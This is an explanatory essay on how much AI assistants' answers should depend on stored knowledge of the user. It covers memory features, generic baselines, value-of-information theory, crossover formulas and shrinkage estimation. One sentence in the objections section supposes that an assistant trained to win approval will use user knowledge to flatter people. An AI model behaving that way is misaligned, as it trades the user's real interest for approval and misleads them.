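# How much an AI assistant's answer should depend on who is asking, and how to measure the gain over a generic answer

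## What an assistant can know about a user, and the generic answer it is compared with

Personalisation means fitting an AI assistant's answer to the person who asked. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text in response to text, and a model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Since 2024, the companies behind these assistants have added memories and links to users' mail, photos and files, so the model can now receive facts about the user along with the question. These facts form a user model, which is whatever a system stores or infers about one person and can use when answering them. A single statement in it, such as "works as a Java developer", is a user attribute. The generic baseline is the answer the person would have received without this knowledge, and the value of personalisation depends on how good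 that baseline is.

AI companies say that an assistant serves you better when it knows you. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), the Google vice-president in charge of the Gemini app, wrote that the best assistants do more than know the world; "they know you and help you navigate it." Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, from August 2025, contrasts the company's goal with an assistant that treats your prompt like "anyone else's prompt". An academic paper, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), similarly argues that each user brings different goals, expertise and cultural background, and that what counts as a benefit depends on whom you ask.

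The opposite view is that most questions, such as how to convert miles to kilometres, have one good answer whoever asks. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) supports this view. It describes a small model trained to pick out the user attributes that should affect an answer. Before training, the model marked "the user is creative" as relevant to a simple factual question, on the ground that the explanation could connect to creative processes. After training on people's judgements, it marked the attribute as irrelevant, on the ground that a basic definition should not change. The people who supplied those judgements marked only about a fifth of attributes as relevant to the given request. Google partly accepts this view in its own design, which *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes as separating general queries from personal ones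 and not personalizing the general ones. The disagreement is therefore about how many questions are personal, and how much personalization improves the answers to them.

### Where the knowledge comes from

The most immediate source of information about a user is the current conversation. The model can read whatever the user has typed or attached there, without any memory feature. For example, a user who opens with "I teach eight-year-olds" has already told the model what they do and how old their students are.

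Standing instructions are statements that the user writes once for all later chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes ChatGPT's custom instructions as direct guidance on what the assistant should know and how it should respond. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a similar feature for Gemini, which stores facts about the user's life, work and preferences. Standing instructions provide only a little information, but it is fairly dependable because the user chose the words.

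Memories of past chats need less effort from the user but involve more guesswork. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, was a list of saved items. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026), the system added to the list only on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a July trip to Singapore, and the items became outdated. The newer method, which OpenAI calls dreaming, is a background process that draws on many conversations and keeps rewriting the stored memories. "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The user doesn't have to ask the system to remember anything. In an example from OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, someone who once mentioned liking Thai food may get a reply that takes this into account when they ask what to have for lunch.

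Connected accounts give an assistant information that the user hasn't told it. Google lists Gmail, Calendar and Drive, Google Photos, saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping, and YouTube history as sources for Gemini. ChatGPT can draw on files in the user's library and on connected apps such as Gmail. These records are harder to interpret because people create them for other purposes. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who buys heavy metal tickets as a birthday present for a brother. The system might infer from the receipt that the user likes heavy metal.

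Users can also share video or their screen with an assistant. In Gemini Live, the mode for spoken conversation, they can do this while they talk, and in a later text chat they can ask Gemini to refer back to the Live conversation. A shared screen can show things that users might not think to type, such as what other documents they have open.

### What the main assistants do by default in late 2026

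By default, all three assistants usually keep a memory of a user's past chats, though the contents differ between assistants.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude's default settings. Memory is on by default for the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, and for members of most business organisations created since 31 October 2026. Members of older organisations have to turn it on. Claude does not save health, ethnicity, religion, politics and similar topics to memory unless the user opts in. It does not save government identity numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status even if the user asks. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude can remember and take into account in recipes for weekly meal prep only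 after the user has opted in. By default, then, Claude's memory leaves out a fact that is essential to planning that user's dinners.

OpenAI describes how ChatGPT's memory works when it is enabled, and Popular Science reports that it is on by default. The sources memory can draw on vary by plan and region. Memory can include sensitive information that the user shares, so an allergy mentioned in passing may well be remembered.

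Gemini learns from past chats by default, but it connects to the user's other Google apps only if the user chooses to allow it. Pressing "Not now" when Gemini offers to connect those apps leaves learning from past chats on, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*. Google began extending the past-chat feature to free users everywhere except Europe in February 2026, according to 9to5Google (2026), and launched it in Britain on 29 April, also on by default, according to PPC Land. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period. Google wants Gemini to avoid "proactive assumptions" about health but to discuss the subject if the user raises it. It is hard to tell whether, under that rule, Gemini would take account of an allergy mentioned in an old email when planning a dinner.

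All three companies let users see at least part of what the assistant has stored about them. Claude shows a list of topics, and ChatGPT shows a summary that OpenAI warns is incomplete. In November 2026, Google added a similar page to Gemini that sorts details under background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. The page is officially for adult subscribers in the United States, although Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, found it working on a free account outside the country.

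### From stored data to an answer

Zhang and colleagues divide the path from a user's data to a finished answer into three steps so that they can test each one separately. The first step, extraction, turns conversations into attributes, which are stable, long-term statements about the user that don't depend on context. A language model reads a person's history in chunks of up to 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each chunk, it lists what the text expresses or implies about the person and gives each item a confidence score. The researchers discard items that score below 0.4 and merge those that overlap. Extraction can introduce mistakes, such as turning a single translation request into "is learning French".

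The assistant must also select which of the user's attributes to use. An attribute is relevant to a request if it should influence the answer, even if the answer doesn't mention it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for personal context only when that is likely to improve a response, and Fortune (2026) reported a similar policy for Gemini's connected apps. Selection is also necessary because a user's data may not fit in the model's input. Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens at once, but according to Venkatachary, a user's emails and photos alone often exceed that by orders of magnitude. The system therefore searches the connected accounts and gives the model only selected pieces. It skips this search for general questions, so the user gets a faster reply.

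In the last step, the model writes the answer. It can mention the attribute ("Given your interest in machine learning...") or use it to shape the content without mentioning it. Zhang and colleagues count this step as a success only if the response is better than a generic one.

Suppose a user asks for a week of dinners, and the user model holds two attributes: a nut allergy, extracted from one remark about a restaurant, and birdwatching, extracted from dozens of chats about binoculars and migration. Selection should keep the allergy and drop the hobby, even though the hobby has far more evidence behind it. The personalised answer is then a plan of seven dinners without nuts.

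### Five baselines for one dinner plan

How much better that plan is than a generic one depends on what "generic" means, and it can mean at least five things. The gain from personalisation is the value of the personalised answer minus the value of the generic answer used as a baseline, so a stronger baseline leaves a smaller gain. The table uses invented numbers and counts the dinners that the user can safely eat. In the personalised plan, all seven are safe.

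| Baseline | What the user receives | Safe dinners | What the stored allergy adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model without the profile | An ordinary plan, with cashew chicken one night and walnut pasta another | 5 | Two dinners, and protection from a reaction |
| Answer that branches | The same plan, with a swap beside each nut dish "if anyone is allergic" | 7 | The trouble of reading two swaps |
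| Best single answer for everyone | A plan that leaves nuts out | 7 | Nothing |
| Clarifying question | "Any allergies?", then a plan to match | 7 | One exchange saved |
| Current conversation only | A plan that uses whatever the user has said in this chat | 5 or 7 | Two dinners if the user kept quiet, nothing if not |

Companies and researchers usually compare a personalised answer with one from the same model without the user's profile. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had one model write two responses, one with the relevant user attributes and one without. Users can get the unpersonalised version themselves by pressing "Try without personalization" in Gemini, starting an "Unpersonalized" temporary chat in ChatGPT or turning memory off for a single chat in Claude. This comparison isolates the effect of the profile, because nothing else changes. It is also the easiest baseline to beat,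 because the model has not been told to allow for differences among unknown readers. It may, for instance, include cashews in a meal plan without mentioning nut allergies. Even so, raters in Zhang and colleagues' study found more than half of the personalised responses no better than the generic ones.

A branching answer gives everyone the same text and lets each reader pick the part that applies. *Dreaming* showcases ChatGPT's memory with an example in which the answer without memory comes close to this. A user asks what to buy for automatic flash control in an underwater photography setup. Without memory, ChatGPT sets out two routes, fibre-optic and electrical, and explains that the exact parts depend on the camera, the housing and the flash unit. With memory, it starts from the user's Sony camera, Nauticam housing and two makes of flash, and recommends one trigger by its product code.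 OpenAI fairly objects that the first answer leaves the user to do the compatibility checks. The parts must all match one another, so the branches multiply. Three choices with two options each make eight combinations, and ten such choices make 1,024. Allergies in a dinner plan mostly just add one swap per affected dish, so memory helps much less there than it does with the photography question.

Woodward's story about buying tyres is a weaker case for memory than it first appears. Any chatbot could have found the tyre size for a 2019 Honda minivan, as Woodward grants. Gemini also suggested one option for daily driving and one for all weathers, and mentioned the family's road trips to Oklahoma, but a generic answer could have offered the same two options to every minivan owner. No generic answer could have included the licence plate number, which Gemini then read from a photo. When the request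 is for a fact about the user, the answer is in the stored data, so there is little to compare with a generic answer.

The best single answer is the one that does best on average if everyone who asks must receive the same text. A branching answer is also one text for all, so it counts among the candidates. That makes the best single answer the strictest of the generic baselines. To find it for the dinner plan, let *p* be the share of askers with a nut allergy, *H* the expected harm that a nut dish does to one of them, and *b* the enjoyment that each of the others loses if a nut-free dish takes its place. Leaving nuts out is better whenever

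*pH* > (1 − *p*)*b*.

If two askers in a hundred have the allergy, the condition is that *H* exceeds 49*b*. A serious allergic reaction is surely worse than 49 slightly duller dinners, even allowing for the people who would notice the cashews in time. So the best single plan has no nuts, and the allergic user gains nothing from the stored allergy. Any remaining gain goes to people without allergies, who could be given cashews if the system knew that they could eat them safely. An empty record would not establish that, especially in Claude, where memory excludes health topics by default. The argument also weakens as the number of excluded foods grows. Hardly anyone would like a plan without nuts, milk, eggs, wheat and shellfish, so the best single answer would then be a plan that lists substitutes.

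This baseline is hard to construct because it requires some idea of who asks and what suits them. The comparisons in Google's marketing only approximate it. Venkatachary contrasts personal recommendations for running shoes with "a list of generic bestsellers", which is a rough guess at what suits most people. That list may be a poor guess for someone with wide feet, but it is harder to beat than whatever a model writes when it has no profile.

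A clarifying question leads to different answers for different people, so it is not strictly generic. But it needs no stored knowledge, so comparing it with an answer that uses memory isolates the value of remembering over asking. For the dinner plan, that value is avoiding one short exchange. The saving matters to someone who plans meals every week, and Anthropic pitches the storage of sensitive topics to such users, who are "tired of re-explaining". Asking also has advantages, since the user can mention a guest who does not eat shellfish or correct an attribute that is out of date. Memory does not always remove the need to ask. In OpenAI's example of a trip to Singapore, the assistant personalises the itinerary using the user's liking for wildlife photography and insistence on air conditioning, but still asks for the exact dates and whether the hotel is fixed.

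One baseline is an answer that uses only the current conversation. Gemini gives this kind of answer when someone switches personalisation off partway through a chat, because it still uses the earlier parts of that chat. A stored nut allergy adds nothing if the user wrote "no nuts, please" three messages ago, but if the user said nothing, this baseline is no better than the model without its profile. The gain from memory therefore depends on what people leave out when they ask. They presumably leave out a serious allergy less often than a dislike of crowded restaurants, which would make memory useful more often for minor preferences than for the facts with the highest stakes. The gain is also harder to measure among people who rely on an assistant's memory, because they may stop mentioning the allergy. If a researcher then switches memory off for a test, the assistant suggests a meal with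 cashews, and the gain looks larger than it would for someone who had never had the feature.

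## The gain from knowing the user: definition, formula and limits

The best single answer is the baseline that allows an exact definition of the gain. Take everyone who asks a certain question, give each of them the answer that suits them best, and average the value they receive. Then subtract the average value when all of them receive the best single answer. If *v*(*a*, *u*) is the value of answer *a* to user *u*, and E stands for the average over users,

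gain = E[maxₐ *v*(*a*, *u*)] − maxₐ E[*v*(*a*, *u*)].

In the term before the minus sign, we choose an answer for each user separately and then average over users. In the term after it, we average first and then choose one answer for everyone.

Suppose people ask an assistant how to undo their last commit in Git, a tool that records versions of code. Three in ten are experienced programmers and the rest are beginners. The assistant can give just the command or a step-by-step explanation, and users would rate these out of ten as follows (the numbers are invented).

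| Answer | Experienced (30%) | Beginners (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare command | 9 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Step-by-step explanation | 6 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Whichever suits the user | 9 | 8 | 8.3 |

The explanation is the best single answer, and the gain is 8.3 − 7.4 = 0.9. All of it goes to the experienced programmers, who make up 30% of the askers and gain three points each. The gain always equals the share of people who would be better off with a different answer, multiplied by their average improvement. It cannot be negative, because anyone best served by the single answer still gets it. A real assistant can still do worse than the best single answer, because it may misjudge which answer suits whom.

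Decision theorists would call the 0.9 a value of information. It is the expected result of choosing with a certain fact minus the expected result of choosing without it, so it is also the most that is worth giving up to learn the fact. If asking "Have you used Git before?" annoys people by more than 0.9 points, the assistant should send the explanation without asking.

The gain depends on what the user model contains. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, consider rules that assign an intervention to each description of a person. They define the gain as the average outcome under the best such rule minus the average outcome under the best single intervention. In the Git example, if the descriptions give no hint of programming experience, no rule can distinguish the two groups, so the gain is zero however much the groups differ.

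Health economists call this quantity the "expected value of individualised care". Olchanski, Cohen and colleagues (2015) describe it as the extra value, in money, of customising care compared with a uniform recommendation to treat everyone or no one. Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, estimated it for 65-year-old prostate cancer patients in the United States. The information was each patient's preferences, such as how heavily they weigh different effects on their quality of life. Choosing the most cost-effective treatment for each patient was worth about $70 million a year, compared with $0.7 million for finding the treatment that was most cost-effective on average. This hundredfold difference suggests that the treatments are nearly equal on average but patients differ a great deal. However, almost all of the $70 million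 gain was lost when insurance kept the treatments' relative costs out of the decision.

### Good's theorem: why more knowledge should not hurt

It seems obvious that an assistant cannot do worse by knowing more. The British statistician I. J. Good proved something close to this in a three-page note in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through the proof step by step. The proof applies to an assistant with little change.

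Let the hypotheses *Hᵢ* be the possible truths about what the user needs, let *Eₖ* be the possible contents of the user model, and let *uᵢⱼ* be the value of answer *j* if hypothesis *i* is true. An assistant that ignores the user model has to settle on one answer, and can expect

maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(*Hᵢ*) P(*Eₖ* | *Hᵢ*) *uᵢⱼ*.

An assistant that reads the user model first can settle on a different answer for each thing it might find there, and can expect

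Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(*Hᵢ*) P(*Eₖ* | *Hᵢ*) *uᵢⱼ*.

The two lines differ only in the position of "max", and a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. In the Git example, the experienced programmers contribute 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 to the average if they get the command, and the beginners contribute 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 if they get the explanation. The total is 8.3, while no single answer averages more than 7.4. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare the result to tax policy. A government that may set a separate tax regime for each state can do at least as well as one that must set the same regime everywhere, because it can still choose the same regime for every state.

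If one answer is best whatever the user model contains, the expected value is the same with or without reading it. Otherwise, reading the user model before answering gives a higher expected value.

Good's argument for making new observations also applies to information an assistant already has, such as a file of notes about a user. Good anticipated this case and replied that existing evidence is a kind of record, and that consulting the record is itself an observation. He concluded that the proof has "justified the decision to make this observation and to use it" as long as doing so takes negligible resources.

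### Objections to the premises

Good's proof is valid, so knowledge can hurt only when one of the proof's premises fails. The premises are that the assistant has correct beliefs, that it uses them correctly, and that learning about the user has no drawbacks of its own.

The premise about beliefs is easy to overlook because the proof uses the chooser's own probabilities. A system that treats every buyer of heavy metal tickets as a heavy metal fan will calculate a gain from reading receipts, but it will recommend the wrong concerts to people who bought the tickets as presents. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson addressed this gap between expected and actual gains in 1931. As Torsell recounts, she showed that over a long series of bets, a better-informed bettor does win at least as much as a less-informed one if the bettor's probabilities match the frequencies of the events. An assistant that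 answers the same kind of question for millions of people is in much the same position, so its expected gains become real only if its probabilities are right about the people it serves.

Beliefs also have to change in the right way when evidence comes in. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment reveals. The prisoner would do better to skip the experiment. More ordinary failings have the same effect. Ahmed and Salow mention 1989 work by the economist John Geanakoplos on agents who forget things, indulge in wishful thinking or take signals at face value, and the last of these is the mistake in the concert ticket example.

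*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested how well language models revise their beliefs by having them guess an animal through yes-or-no questions and classify invented proteins from experimental results. The models generally broke Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a probability should move in response to evidence, but they did far better once they could reason before answering and run code. That is encouraging for the premise, but it covers only part of what an assistant needs. In the protein task, the researchers specified the starting probabilities and how each experiment behaves, whereas an assistant isn't given, for example, the probability that a person who buys heavy metal tickets likes heavy metal.

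An uncertain user attribute, such as "probably works as a Java developer", can still be worth reading. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to uncertain evidence, so long as people give it the right weight.

Ahmed and Salow offer a stranger counterexample, in which the agent reasons well. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of sixty directions, and a glance narrows its position to three neighbouring ones. If the hand points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the observer becomes 67% confident that the number is even, when it is odd. Likewise, if the number is even, the observer will favour odd. An observer who can buy a bet that pays $1 on either for 60 cents will therefore buy the losing one every time after looking, and can work this out in advance. The example depends on the disputed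 idea that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is. An assistant can usually tell exactly which text it has retrieved, so misread receipts are a bigger threat to it than this kind of uncertainty.

Correct beliefs don't help an agent that chooses badly. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser who updates perfectly and picks the worst option available. An assistant can fail more mildly by treating every fact in its input as something to use, as Zhang and colleagues' model did before training when it linked a user's creativity to a basic factual question. An assistant also faces a difficulty that Good's agent doesn't, because it chooses on someone else's behalf. If its training rewarded approval more than usefulness, better knowledge of the user will make it better at winning approval. The gain also depends on what the choice takes into account. In prostate cancer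 treatment, Basu and Meltzer found that using patients' preferences was worth almost nothing under insurance that ignored relative costs, even though the preferences were just as informative there.

Many apparent exceptions can be treated as cases where looking is not free. Wheeler reports the traditional view that when seemingly free information does harm, learning it has a hidden drawback, which has to be weighed against the better choice it allows. For an assistant, the drawbacks include the time spent searching a user's mail, the user's effort in correcting wrong memories, and the loss of privacy. *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?* (Heesen, 2013) analysed a simple model with a penalty for each piece of evidence collected. The best policy was to collect only a little, unless the penalty for a wrong conclusion was very large by comparison. By that standard, it makes sense to check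 for a nut allergy before planning dinners, but much less sense to search five years of email to find out whether someone prefers quiet restaurants.

Observing something can also change it. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and lights it beforehand to check that it is dry. An assistant's memory may have a similar effect if people stop asking about their health because they know it keeps notes. The notes would then improve the answers to the questions people still ask, but people would no longer get answers about their health.

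### Why differences between people are not enough

Even when all the premises hold, the theorem guarantees only that the gain is not negative. Whether it is positive depends on how people differ. The usual test, which looks for differences in how strongly people respond to an option, is misleading. Shchetkina and Berman (2024) use two invented experiments in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* to show why such differences do not always mean that personalising will help.

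A shop sends each customer one of two text messages and records what they spend. Message A might be "sale ends today", and message B might be a warning that few items are left. Let *x* be the customer's income on a scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. In the first experiment, spending is 22 + 0.5*x* after message A and 34 − 1.5*x* after message B. In the second, it is 17 + 0.5*x* after A and 39 − 1.5*x* after B.

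| | A for everyone | B for everyone | Best message for each customer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 24.5 | 26.5 | 26.9 | 0.4 |
| Second experiment | 19.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 0 |

In both experiments, each step up the income scale reduces B's lead over A by two, so an analyst would find the same interaction between income and message. In the first experiment, the two lines cross at an income of 6, and the customers above that point, about a quarter of the total, spend more after message A. In the second, the lines cross at 11, which is four standard deviations above the average income, so practically every customer spends more after B.

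The gain therefore requires a crossover, where one option is best for some people and a different option is best for others. Li and Brunskill give the same condition for subgroups, that at least two do best with different interventions. The Git question has a crossover, because experienced programmers prefer the command and beginners prefer the explanation. Now suppose the assistant is deciding whether to add a warning that one version of the command deletes unsaved work. The warning may save beginners hours and experienced programmers only a few minutes now and then. Despite this large difference, if the warning is worth reading for both groups, the assistant should give it to everyone.

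### A formula for two options

Crossovers come in degrees, and Shchetkina and Berman derive a formula for their size when there are two options. They assume that people's responses to each option follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same standard deviation, σ. Let *d* be the gap between the average responses to the two options, and ρ the correlation between one person's response to the first and the same person's response to the second. Then

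gain = *w* φ(*d*/*w*) − *d*[1 − Φ(*d*/*w*)], where *w* = σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The standard deviation of the difference between a person's responses to the two options is *w*, which measures how much people disagree about which option is better and about the size of the difference. The term 1 − Φ(*d*/*w*) is the share of people for whom the less popular option is better.

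The gain rises with the spread σ, which is how much ratings of the same answer vary from user to user. It falls as the gap *d* between the answers' average ratings grows, because an answer that is far ahead on average will also be the best one for most users. It also falls as the correlation ρ between users' ratings of the two answers rises. If the users who like one answer also like the other, ratings may vary widely while almost everyone agrees on which answer is better. For example, some people rate everything highly and others are hard to please. This alone produces a wide spread and a high correlation, but it gives the assistant no reason to treat them differently.

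Suppose two answers have average ratings of 7.0 and 6.5, each with a spread of 1. If the correlation is 0.5, *w* is 1, about 31% of users would be better off with the answer with the lower average, and the gain is 0.5 × (−0.309) + 0.352, or about 0.20. If the correlation is 0.9, *w* falls to 0.45, only 13% of users would be better off with that answer, and the gain is about 0.03. The table shows other cases.

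| Gap | Spread | Correlation | Share better off with the less popular answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 13% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.57 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 16% | 0.08 |

These gains are upper limits, because they assume that the assistant knows exactly how each user would rate both answers. Even so, 0.20 is small compared with an average rating of 7.0. The correlation is probably high in many real cases, because two answers from one model to the same question tend to share most of their content, so a user who finds one helpful will usually find the other helpful too. Larger gains are more likely when the candidate answers differ in kind, like the bare command and the long explanation.

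### Two trials of flu messages

To test their model on real people, Shchetkina and Berman reanalysed two large randomised field experiments in which behavioural scientists sent text messages to encourage flu vaccination. One covered 689,693 Walmart customers and compared 22 messages with no message. The other covered 74,811 patients with upcoming appointments at Penn Medicine and Geisinger, two American health systems, and compared 19 messages with no message.

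The researchers tried five methods for choosing each person's message. They fitted each method on 70% of the people and tested it on those of the rest who happened to have received the message it would have picked for them. The best single message led to vaccination rates of 31.2% at Walmart and 31.5% at the health systems. Personalised messages chosen by the most successful method raised these to 32.4% and 37.3%, relative gains of 4% and 18%. These figures somewhat overstate the gain from personalisation, since each is the best of five results. The other four methods gained between 0% and 3% at Walmart and between 3% and 11% at the health systems. A version of the formula for many options, which also allows for errors in predicting people's responses, gave gains of 1% and 18%.

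These similar campaigns differed so much because of the spread, meaning how far people's chances of vaccination varied in ways that the recorded facts could predict. It was 0.078 at Walmart and 0.267 at the health systems. The average results of the messages varied equally little in the two trials, and the correlation, 0.61 at Walmart against 0.80 at the health systems, favoured a larger gain at Walmart. Part of the health systems' larger spread was of no use for choosing messages, because it separated people who get vaccinated whatever they are sent from people who don't. But putting the spread and the correlation into the expression for *w* still gives about 0.17 for the health systems and 0.07 for Walmart. When Shchetkina and Berman gave the Walmart trial the health systems' spread and changed nothing else, its predicted gain rose from 0.4 to 10.1 percentage points. With Walmart's spread,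 the health systems' predicted gain fell from 5.7 points to zero.

Most of the extra spread came from better records. The health systems' records included everything in the Walmart data, such as age, sex and insurance, plus details such as each patient's past flu vaccinations, smoking, weight and marital status. When the researchers used only the facts that both trials had, the health systems' spread dropped from 0.267 to 0.089, close to Walmart's. The Walmart trial had nine times as many people, but this did not make up for the missing facts. Similarly, a few facts about a user that bear on the question can help an assistant more than many general ones.

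Shchetkina and Berman also conclude that reducing the correlation by 1% would increase the gain more than a 1% improvement in any other ingredient, in both trials. For the health systems, it raises the predicted gain from 5.71 to 6.01 points, while a 1% increase in spread raises it to 5.89. The evidence for Walmart is weak because slightly more accurate predictions appear to reduce the gain in those simulations. That makes little sense, so differences that small are probably noise.

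### Why more options can mean a smaller gain

One way to lower the correlation is to write options that work in different ways, but such options may also have very different averages. If one is much better than the others for nearly everyone, the gain shrinks. For the same reason, adding options can reduce the gain. Adding options never lowers the value of giving each person their own best option, but it can raise the value of the best single option by more.

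Shchetkina and Berman simulated this with options that each had a 90% chance of being exactly average and a 10% chance of being unusually good or bad. When there were only a few options, all of them were usually average, and matching them to people helped. With more options, there was likely to be an outstanding one, and the gain from matching fell, even though the choices were made with perfect knowledge of everyone's responses. In practice, having more options also leaves less data about each one.

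The Git question shows the same effect if someone writes a third answer, with the command on the first line and the explanation underneath, and both groups rate it 8. The best single answer now averages 8.0 instead of 7.4. Giving each user their favourite still averages 8.3, so the gain drops from 0.9 to 0.3. A team that judged its assistant by the gain alone would count the third answer as a setback, although it serves experienced programmers better than the old explanation did and beginners just as well.

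## How far evidence about one person should move the answer

The formula for two options assumes that an assistant knows exactly how each user would rate both answers. In practice it has only some past chats, and people are inconsistent. Someone who asks for a two-line summary may like short answers in general, or may just be about to board a train. The statistical remedy is shrinkage, which moves an estimate about one person towards the population average, and moves it further when there is less evidence about that person.

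Suppose an assistant is estimating how much detail a user likes, on a scale where the average is 5. Let τ² be the variance between people, meaning how much their usual preferences differ. Let σ² be the noise variance, meaning how much a single request varies around that person's usual preference. After *n* requests, the best estimate is

5 + *w* × (average of the user's requests − 5), where *w* = *n*τ² / (*n*τ² + σ²).

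The weight *w* is the share of the estimate that comes from the user's record. If τ² is 1 and σ² is 4, *w* is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 after one request and 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 after sixteen. For a user whose requests average 7, the estimate is 5.4 after one request and 6.6 after sixteen.

The weight *w* balances two sources of error. Staying close to the population average misses some of how the user differs from it, which adds (1 − *w*)²τ² to the expected squared error. Noise in the user's record adds another *w*²σ²/*n*. The formula gives the *w* that minimizes the total.

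| Requests seen | Weight on the user | Error if the assistant ignores the user | Error if it takes the record at face value | Error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

After a single request, relying only on the user's record gives four times the mean squared error of ignoring it. Relying only on the record does better once the number of requests, *n*, is larger than σ²/τ², which is four here. An accurate record can therefore make answers worse if the assistant gives it too much weight.

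### When a better estimate changes the answer

An assistant can adjust the level of detail by degrees, but many choices are all or nothing. In the Git example, three in ten askers were experienced programmers, and the bare command is the better choice only if the user has more than a 4/7 chance (about 57%) of being one.

Suppose the user once mentioned something that experienced programmers are three times as likely to mention as beginners. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the user is experienced rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of 56%. The assistant has learned a lot but should still send the explanation. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises the probability to 79%, which makes the command the better answer.

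How strong the evidence must be to change an answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. Weak evidence of a nut allergy can be enough to keep nuts off the menu, because an allergic reaction is so much worse than a dull dinner, while equally weak evidence about a person shouldn't change an answer about Git.

### Test scores and batting averages

Shrinkage has a long history in educational testing. A test score is partly luck, so someone with a very high score will probably do a little worse next time. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, sets out a formula from Truman Kelley's 1947 textbook:

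estimated true score = *R* × (observed score) + (1 − *R*) × (group average).

*R* is the test's reliability, the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores. Everyone gets the group average if *R* is 0 and keeps their own score if *R* is 1. In the example about detail, true preferences have a variance of 1 and single requests have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so *R* is 0.2, the same weight as before.

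To use the formula, an assistant needs to know how much people differ. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, estimated this from the records themselves. If many people's records are more spread out than luck alone would make them, the excess reflects real differences. They used 18 baseball players' batting averages after 45 at-bats in the 1970 season to predict how each would do in the rest of it. The weight on a player's own record was 0.209, so 45 at-bats were about as informative as one request in the example. By the same figures, a player would need about 170 at-bats before his own record got half the weight.

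Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and gave the closer prediction for 15 of the 18 players. Efron and Morris built on a 1961 result by James and Stein, who showed that shrinking lowers the total expected error whenever there are three or more quantities to estimate, whatever their true values. Scientific American's *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977) introduced the result to general readers as an exception to the rule that the average of past events is usually the best guess about the future.

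The players all had equally long records, but an assistant's users don't. Efron and Morris also estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador, some of which had much noisier data than others. The city with the highest recorded rate, 29% above what its age structure predicted, had the noisiest data, and shrinkage reduced its figure to 3.5%. The city with the second-highest rate had much better data, so its figure fell only from 21% to 19%, well above the first city's new estimate. Similarly, the most striking item in a user model may be the one with the least evidence supporting it.

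### Users whom the average misleads

The guarantee covers the total error, so shrinkage can make the predictions for some individuals worse. Roberto Clemente got a hit in 40% of his first 45 at-bats. The shrunken estimate for the rest of his season was 29%, and he hit 34.6%, so the estimate missed by slightly more than his raw average did. Efron and Morris had included him on purpose because they knew from earlier seasons that he was exceptionally good.

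Their remedy was to limit how far shrinkage can move anyone from their own record. With one such limit, the prediction for Clemente was 35.1%, and the total error was still only a third of that from raw averages. But the limit also keeps predictions close to records that are low because of bad luck. Thurman Munson started at 17.8% and went on to hit 31.6%. The prediction for him was 24.4% with full shrinkage but only 21.8% with the limit. The 45 at-bats could not show that Clemente's start owed more to skill and Munson's more to luck, though past seasons could have, at least for Clemente.

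Another remedy is to shrink towards the average of a more suitable group. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks about a drug, and pharmacists on average want a detail level of 8, compared with 5 for the public. If the variances are the same as before, a single request at 7 should give an estimate of 7.8 instead of 5.4. The assistant should treat the request as slightly less technical than usual for a pharmacist.

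Everyone belongs to many groups, and Brennan criticizes Kelley's formula for giving a person a separate estimated score for each one. The pharmacist may also be a beginner at cooking and a native speaker of Portuguese, and each of these groups suggests a different average. Two users with identical records will also get different estimates if the assistant assigns them to different groups. Few people would object to an assistant using someone's profession to estimate what they know about drugs, but using their age band or nationality in the same way amounts to stereotyping, and it does the most harm to people who least resemble their group.

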